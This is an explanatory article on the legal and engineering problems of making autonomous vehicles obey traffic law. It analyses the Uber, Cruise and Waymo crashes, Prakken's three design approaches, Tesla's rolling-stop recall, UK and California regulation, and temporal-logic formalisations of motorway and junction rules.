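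Almost all of the failure came after the car detected Herzberg. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked some object at her position from then on. She became visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before the crash. The software misinterpreted what she was and where she was going. It was designed without a goal for a pedestrian in the middle of a block, and without an emergency response for a collision it could make less severe but not prevent.

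Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have identified Herzberg and triggered controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with its own emergency braking system, which had been switched off while Uber's software drove. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the simulated car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Both companies stood to benefit from favorable results, and Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

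The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Herzberg had broken Arizona law by crossing where she did. But Arizona also requires drivers to take care not to hit any pedestrian on the road, including one who shouldn't be there. Software built on the assumption that pedestrians will obey the law and cross only at crosswalks therefore leaves out part of the driver's legal duty.

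### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

Five years later, a robotaxi tracked a pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute and still dragged her along the street. The car belonged to Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a partly redacted analysis of the crash it had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from that analysis and examined them from a safety engineering perspective.

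On the evening of 2 October, the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was walking across the far side of the junction, in a crosswalk but against her signal. The Cruise car's model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane. She did leave the lane in time, but then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car.

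Koopman argues that speeding up towards her was inconsistent with California's rule, under which a driver approaching a person in a crosswalk "shall reduce the speed". The rule also allows "any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe, so the car may not have broken it, and Koopman calls this a potential violation. Still, correctly predicting that nobody will be hit may not be enough to satisfy a duty of care. If she had turned back, the car would have had less time to stop than if it had slowed down.

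About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own, but not whether they would conflict with each other, so it did not predict that she might be thrown into the car's lane. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. It sent a braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to "occupied space" rather than a tracked person, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

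Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided her completely. That is hard to reconcile with what Exponent also says in its summary, that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, about two seconds earlier. Its conclusion that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her is more plausible, since people typically need 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

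The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its next action depended on whether the software placed the impact at the front, rear, left or right. The software estimated this from the woman's track just before the collision, but the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane, so it inferred that she had been beside the car and had hit its side.

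A side impact called for a less severe response than a frontal one, so the car tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove off again with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which triggered a fault response that stopped the car.

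Better classification would not have prevented this second movement, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person, whether or not it had identified a pedestrian. It got her position wrong. Most of her body was hidden from the lidar, but a side camera recorded her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software detected her legs briefly without ever classifying or tracking them. The design also had gaps that no sensor could have filled. It did not account for collisions between other road users, and none of the four impact locations described a person under the car.

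Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. In a statement quoted by NHTSA, the company said its cars could wrongly pull over after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", and that a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was. Koopman proposes a more general rule that a car that has probably hit somebody and then lost track of them should not move until remote assistance staff, who advise driverless cars from a distance, approve the move. Cruise's staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving.

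### Santa Monica, 2026: a child out of sight

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child.

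Accounts differ on where she came from. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that she came from behind a tall SUV, which NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes as double-parked. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account based on video from the school and the car, states that she got out of the fifth car in a queue at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV, stopped in front of it.

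The difference affects what a driver could have anticipated. A double-parked SUV might hide anyone, while children are likely to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time.

The NTSB confirms that the Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, but gives no impact speed. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo describes the model as peer-reviewed, but its post does not include the calculation. The comparison also puts the human driver in "this same situation", so it apparently leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would already have been going more slowly.

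A small difference in speed could have been enough. Braking equally hard over the same distance removes the same amount from the square of the speed. If the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before impact, a car that started braking at speed $v$ would have stopped before reaching her if

$$v^2<17^2-6^2=253$$

which means any speed below about 15.9 mph. The girl was hit in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a limit of 15 mph. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped short of her. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance and that the car reacted equally fast, and it relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed.

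Waymo says the software detected her as soon as she began to emerge, which implies that the parked or queuing vehicles hid her from the car until then. Nothing in its account suggests that the software misclassified her afterwards. It is unclear from the three accounts whether the software represents children who might be hidden near a school, or whether it slows down for them. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious, given the school, the time of day and the children already in view. It planned to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to the posted limits.

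## Why can traffic law not be copied straight into a program?

A speed limit is easy to encode because a program only has to compare the car's speed with the number on the sign. NHTSA asked whether the car in the Santa Monica crash was appropriately cautious near a school, and a program has no such number to check for that. Traffic codes contain both kinds of rules, and a driver has to follow them all.

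In 2017 Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence and law, studied Dutch traffic law to work out what a fully autonomous car would need to comply with it. He found much of it well suited to machines. It has few rules compared with tax or social security law, legislators seldom change them, and most are concrete because road users have to coordinate quickly. The difficulties come from a smaller group of provisions and from law outside the traffic code, and many of these difficulties have counterparts in other countries.

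### Words that call for judgement

California forbids driving at a speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent" for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. This applies even within the posted limit, so a car doing 25 mph in a 25 mph zone can break the rule in fog. Lawyers call such wording open-textured, meaning that people agree on how it applies in plain cases, but nobody can list in advance how it applies in all the others. The "all due care" that California drivers owe a pedestrian in a crosswalk is another example.

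Even a rule that looks like physics can contain a judgement. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are already so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. The distance a car needs is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_r$ its reaction time and $a$ how hard it brakes. At 14 metres per second, with half a second to react, a car needs 21 metres if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared and 40 metres if it brakes at a gentle 3. A car 30 metres from the line can therefore stop, but only by braking fairly sharply, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Somebody has to choose the value of $a$ that counts as reasonable, and the Dutch legislature has not.

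Always choosing the most cautious value can itself break the law. Prakken recounts how Californian police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car at 25 mph for safety, but California prohibits driving so slowly as to block "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless safety or another law requires it.

Some terms in traffic law are clear to people and difficult only for machines. Dutch road users must not cut across "motorised funeral processions", and drivers must give way to people who walk with difficulty. A detector whose classes are person, car, truck and bus would label the procession as several cars.

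### Exceptions and rulings outside the text

The Dutch rule for a red light is "rood licht: stop" (red light: stop). Prakken notes that a driver may still carefully pass a red light to get a wounded person to hospital, because a general principle of Dutch law excuses an offence that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. The traffic regulations don't state this exception next to the rule, so a program containing only the regulations would treat the red light as absolute. If the principle were added, the program would have to determine what is necessary and which interests are legitimate.

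The regulations are also subordinate to a statute that forbids any behaviour that causes or may cause "danger on the road" or impedes traffic. According to Prakken, this provision prohibits dangerous driving that no specific rule covers, and creates an exception to any specific rule when following it would be dangerous. So a programmer cannot conclude that a manoeuvre is legal just because one article permits it.

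Traffic legislation sometimes leaves conflicts between rules for courts to resolve. A Dutch driver who pulls out, reverses or changes lanes must "give way to all other traffic", which can conflict with the ordinary priority rules. The legislation did not settle which rule prevailed, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the duty to give way did.

Court decisions about who pays compensation after a crash matter too. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle is liable for injuring a pedestrian or cyclist unless the owner can prove force majeure, an event beyond the driver's responsibility. Courts almost never accept that defence if the victim was under 14. They also expect drivers to anticipate cyclists without lights, and one court remarked that such cyclists are not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam. In practice, a careful driver has to allow for other people's offences,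 which Uber's software in Tempe did not do.

### Other places and other authorities

In California, a driver may turn right on red after stopping, unless a sign forbids it. New York City forbids the turn unless a sign allows it, and Germany allows it only where there is a green arrow sign beside the signal. By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 US metropolitan areas (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

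Differences in traffic law between places mostly mean extra work for developers of a system with explicit rules, who can store a separate set for each place and keep it up to date. The differences are harder to handle in a network trained by imitation. NVIDIA's recordings come from 25 countries, and a turn that is lawful in one recording may be illegal where the car is driving.

People can also override the signs. California makes it an offence to wilfully disobey a "lawful order, signal, or direction of a peace officer", and Dutch law ranks an official's instructions above signs and rules. That priority takes one line of code to write, but the car also has to work out whether somebody is giving an instruction, whether they have the authority to give it, and what it means. A road worker holding up a stop sign in front of a green light poses the same problem.

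On 6 November 2026, by Potter's account, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video in which the Waymo comes dangerously close to a patrol car and signals as if to go around. An officer swerved in front to slow it down. The reports do not establish whether the software failed to recognise the police vehicles or recognised them and missed the meaning of their movements. The second failure would be harder to fix with a better detector, because the officers gave the instruction only through how they drove.

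Finally, many duties are written for human drivers. After a crash in which someone is hurt, a California driver must give the injured person "reasonable assistance", which can include arranging transport to a doctor. Remote staff can phone an ambulance, but the car cannot fulfil that duty through its choice of path or speed. Prakken argues that who counts as the driver matters only when somebody classifies the behaviour afterwards, because a designer needs to know only what the car should do. That works for keeping to the right, but less well for assistance, which the designer has to divide between the car and the company's employees.

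### Prakken's three designs

Prakken compares three ways of building a car that conforms to traffic law. In one, which he calls regimentation, the designers guarantee in advance that the car will not do anything unlawful, for instance by checking its possible behaviour against a model of the law. The car itself does no legal reasoning. Engineers make conventional machines safe this way, but the approach requires them to foresee the situations the machine will meet, which they can't do for a car on a public road.

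In the reasoning design, the car stores a representation of the law and applies it to its planned actions as it drives. Prakken considers the handling of rules with exceptions and priorities largely solved, because existing logics can do it. But these logics don't enable a car to recognise an exception that nobody programmed, or to decide whether a speed is reasonable. Researchers in AI and law had built programs that construct arguments from past cases, but many of these were meant to help a lawyer prepare both sides of a dispute, while a car needs one reliable answer immediately. Prakken also found the Dutch case law too sparse and inconsistent to train a statistical model on.

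In the training design, the car learns lawful behaviour from many examples without consulting a rule. This does not guarantee that it will obey the law, and developers can only test the result. Prakken reports a warning by two legal scholars, Leenes and Lucivero, that a collection of test scenarios contains an unstated model of traffic law, which may be incomplete or too simple without anybody noticing.

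Prakken doesn't choose between the three designs, but he thinks all of them need a formal statement of the law, if only to check the car against, because whether an action is lawful usually depends on how several articles interact. In all three, following the explicit rules is not enough. The ban on causing danger and the liability cases require a car to slow down for a busy shopping street, a bus stop or an obstacle that blocks its view, whether or not a sign requires it. Drivers also sometimes break a rule in a way that society accepts, such as changing lanes where it is forbidden to pass a stationary vehicle when nothing is coming. Prakken therefore describes a car's behaviour as guided by rules rather than governed by them.

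For the vague terms, he suggests that designers could choose a policy that clearly complies instead of trying to capture the terms' full meaning. Ideally, industry, government and perhaps insurers would have agreed on that policy. For the yellow light, it might be "stop whenever braking at 3 metres per second squared is enough". A program can use that figure, though a court could still find it wrong in a particular case.

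*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) discusses Prakken's challenges and describes a system by Bhuiyan that encodes Queensland's overtaking rules in a logic of obligations and exceptions. Bhuiyan tested it on simulated overtaking scenarios, which domain experts helped interpret. The 2022 paper proposes to simplify such systems by using one module to evaluate the rules and another to gather facts about the scene. This makes the legal part easier to write and inspect, but the second module must still determine whether a gap is safe or a person is waiting to cross.

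Some of Prakken's evidence comes from a 2014 article, which said that Google's car registered pedestrians as column-shaped blurs and could not have spotted an officer waving at the roadside. Perception has improved enormously since then, but the incident on Interstate 280 suggests that self-driving cars still respond unreliably to the police, at least when officers signal through how they drive.

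### Tesla's rolling stop

California requires a driver at a stop sign to "stop at a limit line", even when the junction is empty. Many drivers instead slow to walking pace, look, and carry on. In October 2020 Tesla programmed this habit into a test version of Full Self-Driving, software that steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision.

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions under which a car would go through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The driver had to have enabled this function in the settings. The junction had to have stop signs on every approach and speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road into it. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph, with sufficient visibility, and the software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

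Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. A software update to 53,822 cars removed the function that let them roll through stop signs. NHTSA objected to the function because failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash, though Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries. NHTSA leaves traffic offences to the states, so it treated the function as a safety defect. Green Car Reports notes that rolling through stop signs also violates most state laws.

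The recall is unusual because the software worked as intended. The defect was in its specification, so Tesla estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had it.

There is a reasonable case for copying human custom. At 5.6 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard stops within about 1.7 metres, so it can still respond to somebody who appears. Other drivers expect customary behaviour, and a car that always follows the letter of the law can surprise or obstruct them, as in Prakken's example of a queue in which everyone drives a few miles per hour above the limit. A network that learns from recordings will pick up such customs anyway, unless the developers filter them out, as NVIDIA does.

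But Tesla's conditions, unlike the legal rule, depended on detecting pedestrians. "No relevant pedestrian detected" is true both when the junction is empty and when the software has missed somebody. The law requires a stop in both cases. Stopping gives the car more frames in which to find the person, and even if the software still misses them, it gives the person time to see what the car is doing.

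The function also shifted discretion from police officers to Tesla. An officer who sees someone roll through an empty junction may let it go, but the driver cannot count on that. Tesla turned this occasional leniency into standing permission for tens of thousands of cars, without asking a legislature.

The case for strict compliance seems stronger at stop signs, since a full stop takes a few seconds. It is weaker when a car is stuck behind a broken-down lorry and may not cross the line beside it, because waiting indefinitely blocks the road and may break another rule. Ranking the rules can help there, but lawmakers could also write the accepted exceptions into traffic law so that each company doesn't have to invent its own.

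### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain still uses the human driver as its standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". To count as travelling legally, the car need only have "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

The Act requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". Courts have long experience of applying a closely similar phrase, because British law defines the offence of careless driving as driving below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The government has said that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. It is still lower than the Dutch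 standard for a collision between two motor vehicles, under which, in Prakken's account, only a perfect driver fully escapes liability.

A standard like this handles unstated exceptions well, since a careful driver would know about them. It doesn't give an engineer a braking rate, though regulators can supply one for narrow situations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes guidance that models how a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The automated system should avoid any crash that this driver would have avoided. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 23 metres before it begins to slow. Nobody has an equally simple model of how a careful driver behaves near a school.

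Between June and September 2025, the Department for Transport was still collecting evidence on what the principles should contain, and the government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027. Until the principles take effect, developers know the wording of the standard their cars will have to meet but not how officials will test whether they meet it.

The Act deals more directly with duties addressed to a human. In essence, its test is whether the car did something that would have been an offence if a person had been in control. The person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Instead, the regulator can fine the company behind the system or withdraw the authorisation.

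### California's notices of noncompliance

In the autumn of 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped it, but there was no driver to ticket. According to Cheddar, a sergeant said officers could leave a parking ticket with a vehicle but could cite only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. The Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explains that such citations had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence.

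Jacobs points out in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that California had already passed a law in 2024 to close this gap. The regulations took effect only on 1 July 2026, and they let an officer who observes an alleged violation issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

*Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the procedure. The officer leaves the notice in the car with its registration papers, hands it to a company representative, or sends it to the company's address. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the car's driving had endangered others. The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the company must correct. If the company cannot correct it, or the violations continue,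 the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

News reports often call these notices tickets, but the memo attaches no fine to them. That may be an advantage, because a threat to Waymo's permit is harder for the company to dismiss than a fine, provided that the DMV is willing to act on it. According to figures that Maxwell cites, Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026. The fines totalled $957,008, or about $115 each, which a company of Waymo's size can treat as a cost of doing business.

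In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, engineering professor Ahmed Banafa calls the rules the only way to force companies to improve, while state senator Dave Cortese doubts that they will dramatically change how companies operate in the short term. California State Assembly analysts had counted only two DMV actions against manufacturers since the state began to authorise driverless cars. But the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it could show that its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. The attempt to pass the traffic break was one of the incidents behind the order.

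The new regulations also change how some official directions reach a car. During an emergency, local officials can mark out an area and order companies to remove their cars from it within two minutes. A program can evaluate a boundary on a map, unlike an officer's wave, but a boundary cannot direct a single car through a junction. A further law will let local authorities penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, but Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that it does not take effect until July 2028.

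## How are traffic rules translated into formal logic, and how well does it work?

A program can check a drive against a traffic rule only if the rule is written as a formula whose terms are all defined by quantities the program can compute, such as positions and speeds. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues split this work into two tasks in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017). Codification writes the rule in logic but leaves terms such as "safe distance" undefined, and concretisation then gives each term a precise meaning. Concretisation is harder because engineers have to settle questions that the law leaves open, while codification often takes a single line.

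### Always, eventually, until

Ordinary logic joins true-or-false statements with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if … then" ($\Rightarrow$). Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now and always from now on |
| $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true now or will eventually be true |
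| $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ | $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true, and $\psi$ does become true |
| $\mathbf{O}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ has been true at least once |
| $\mathbf{P}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ was true at the previous moment |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[0,5]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ will be true at some point in the next 5 seconds |

Linear temporal logic deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits like the one in the last row. Signal temporal logic also works directly with measured quantities such as speed. In their 2023 review, *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues found that researchers preferred signal temporal logic for traffic rules.

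The review illustrates the notation with a rule about pedestrians, which looks like this with the names written out:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{on road}\Rightarrow(\text{slowing}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{on pavement})\big)$$

In words, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until the pedestrian reaches the pavement. Taken literally, a car that has stopped to wait violates the formula because it is no longer slowing. The "until" also requires the pedestrian to reach the pavement eventually, so a road worker who stays in the road makes the formula false whatever the car does. Writing "slowing or stopped" and using a weaker version of "until" would easily fix both problems. The formula is only an illustration in the review, but a program would check it exactly as written.

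Most formalised traffic rules have the form "always, if the premise is true, then so is the conclusion". The premise describes when the rule applies, and exceptions go into it with a "not" in front. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) treat the German ban on passing on the right this way in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Their premise excludes cars in an acceleration lane, cars in a lane that diverges from the main road, and cars in dense traffic, among others. German law gives no figure for dense traffic that a car could use, so they defined it as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

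### Keeping a safe distance

Section 4 of the German road traffic regulations requires a driver to stay far enough behind another vehicle to "pull up safely" if it suddenly slows down or stops. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) translates this and eight other rules for motorways into temporal logic.

They began by collecting the relevant law, which included the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary as well as the regulations. Next they restated each rule in precise everyday language, so that lawyers could check it. The restated rule requires a car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the car has a fixed time to restore it. They then defined the predicates and combined them into a formula:

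$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{same lane}\wedge\text{ahead}\wedge\neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}\big(\text{cut in}\wedge\mathbf{P}\,\neg\,\text{cut in}\big)\Rightarrow\text{safe distance}\Big)$$

The part that begins with $\neg\,\mathbf{O}$ is the exception. "Cutting in now, but not a moment ago" is true only at the instant a cut-in begins, so the part means that no cut-in has begun in the last $t_c$ seconds. They set $t_c$ to 3.

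Each predicate has a geometric definition. Another vehicle is ahead if its rear bumper is further along the road than the car's front bumper. Two vehicles are in the same lane if both are at least partly in it. A vehicle is cutting in if it overlaps both the car's lane and another lane and is angled towards the car's lane. A lorry that drifts over the line into the car's lane therefore counts as cutting in, even if its driver doesn't mean to change lanes.

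The distance itself comes from the physics of braking. If the rear car has speed $v_r$, reaction time $t_d$ and maximum braking $b_r$, and the front car has speed $v_f$ and maximum braking $b_f$, then the safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v_r t_d+\frac{v_r^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The safe distance is the distance the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance the front car needs. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, braking of 10 metres per second squared for the rear car, and 10.5 for the front car. With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the safe distance is 6 + 20 − 19, or about 7 metres. German driving schools teach a rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres, which gives 36 metres.

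With these values, a car can restore a safe distance after a cut-in by braking gently. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second when one moves in 5 metres ahead of the other. The safe distance is 11 metres, but it falls quickly as the rear car slows. If the rear car brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared for 3 seconds, the gap grows to about 7 metres and the safe distance falls to about 6.

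### Seven metres or forty?

The best-known alternative formula belongs to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in 2017. It assumes that the rear car accelerates at rate $a$ for its whole reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at only a moderate rate $b_r$, while the front car brakes as hard as it can, at $b_f$:

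$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Take both cars at 20 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and front-car braking of 8. If the rear car brakes at 4, then

$$d_{\min}=10+0.25+\frac{21^2}{8}-\frac{20^2}{16}\approx 40\text{ metres}$$

If it brakes at 6 instead, the distance is 22 metres. All four distances in this table are for the same two cars at the same speed.

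| Formula | Assumptions about the rear car | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | Reacts in 0.3 s, brakes at 10 m/s² | 7 m |
| The same formula | Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 10 m/s² | 21 m |
| RSS | Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 m |
| RSS | Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 40 m |

A car that follows at 30 metres satisfies the first three rows and violates the last. The German regulations contain none of these values, so whoever programs the car has to choose them. Assuming a low value for the rear car's braking is cautious, because the car will still stop in time on a poor surface or with worn tyres. But on a busy motorway other drivers tend to move into a gap of 40 metres, so the car has to drop back again. A regulator could fix the values, much as UN Regulation 157 does for its model of a careful driver.

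Both formulas also depend on how one reads the statute, which mentions a leading vehicle that suddenly stops. If that includes a lorry that hits a stationary obstacle and stops almost at once, the last term of the formula disappears and the distance rises from 40 metres to 65. According to the legal commentary that Rizaldi and colleagues cite, the test is whether the rear vehicle could stop behind one that brakes in an emergency, which justifies keeping the term.

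RSS isn't a translation of any country's traffic law, and in a later paper Maierhofer's group objects that it therefore has no legal basis. This is a fair objection to using RSS to test whether driving is legal, but it matters less for safety, where RSS only needs its assumptions about braking and reaction time to be true.

### How many human drivers comply?

Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of their nine rules on drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways. Each recording lasts several seconds, and because the rules begin with "always", a vehicle fails if it breaks a rule at any moment.

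| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary hard braking | 94.9% |
| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding traffic | 99.8% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No U-turns or reversing | 100% |
| Keeping an emergency lane free in congestion | 100% |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The three perfect scores show that the program reported no false violations, but not that it would catch real ones. An "if … then" statement is true whenever its premise is false, so every driver on a free-flowing road complies with the rule for congestion.

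Few vehicles seem to have broken more than one rule, since the failure rates for the individual rules add up to about 65% and 63% of vehicles broke at least one. Perhaps drivers who follow too closely are usually stuck behind someone slower and so have little chance to speed.

The required distance grows quickly when the rear vehicle is faster, which helps explain why more than a third of vehicles failed a test that requires only 7 metres when both vehicles travel at 72 km/h. A car travelling at 126 km/h behind a lorry at 79 km/h needs about 49 metres, and drivers who are about to overtake often get closer than that. The test also assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is far too short for a human, so even fewer drivers would have passed with realistic values.

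Esterle and colleagues tested their own safe-distance rule on recordings of merging traffic. With a reaction time of 1 second, they found violations about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. These figures are not comparable with the 37% in the motorway study, which is the share of vehicles that broke the rule at any point. A driver who gets too close for one second out of ten would count as a violator in that study, but would be in violation only 10% of the time. They also found that about a quarter of lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

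Either many drivers break the law, or the formulas are stricter than the law. Recordings alone can't show which, because nobody knows how a court would have judged each vehicle. They can still expose gross errors. Esterle and colleagues point out that a rule that nearly everyone breaks has probably been formalised wrongly, and they used their recordings to correct several predicates.

Maierhofer and colleagues expect that self-driving cars could obey such rules strictly without disrupting traffic, because they react faster than people and so can safely follow more closely. This is plausible for following distance, but quick reactions don't help a car that keeps to the speed limit while a fifth of the vehicles around it are speeding.

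### Rules for junctions

*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added five rules, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority signs, left turns, and the German rule that traffic from the right goes first where no sign or signal sets the priority.

For priority, they gave each sign a number for each direction of travel. A stop sign is 1, a give-way sign is 2, a road without a sign is 3, and a priority road is 4 or 5. The program compares two numbers to determine who goes first. If they are equal, traffic from the right goes first. This works for most junctions, although some countries have no rule for when cars arrive from every direction at once.

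The car must also not "endanger" a vehicle that has priority. The formalisation defines this as not making the other vehicle brake at 1 metre per second squared or more within 15 metres. The car must also leave the area where their paths cross at least 1 second before the other vehicle arrives, or wait until half a second after the other vehicle has left.

The formula requires a car to stop at a yellow light if it can do so without braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. The Dutch legislature wrote "reasonably possible" without giving a threshold, so this one applies only for users of the formula. A car travelling at 14 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop at that rate, not counting its reaction time.

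The formal rule for stop signs requires a car to stand still for 3 seconds within a metre of the line, whereas the text of the German sign requires drivers to stop but does not specify for how long. About 90% of vehicles at two recorded junctions complied with the formal rule, but most of them did so automatically because they never passed a stop sign. Of the vehicles that did pass one, at least a fifth must have broken the rule. Some rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

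The junction rules also refer to the future. Whether a left turn is lawful depends on whether an oncoming car will go straight on or turn. When the formula is applied to a recording, the program can check what the oncoming car did next and give a definite answer. During a drive, the car has to predict what the other vehicle will do, so the same formula gives only a probable answer. The motorway rule about making room for vehicles about to join from a slip road has the same problem.

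Maierhofer and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists, pedestrian crossings, buses and police officers' signals, and assumed that nothing blocks the car's view. They listed pedestrians and cyclists as future work.

### Does the formula match the law?

A formula can be precise and still differ from the rule it translates. Under German law, a driver who overtakes must return to the right "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues wrote this as an equivalence, in which the car moves back exactly when there is enough room. Esterle and colleagues relaxed it to a ban on moving back before there is enough room. A car that overtakes and then stays in the left lane for the rest of its journey violates the first version but not the second. (A separate German rule requires drivers to keep right, but Esterle and colleagues left its formalisation for later.)

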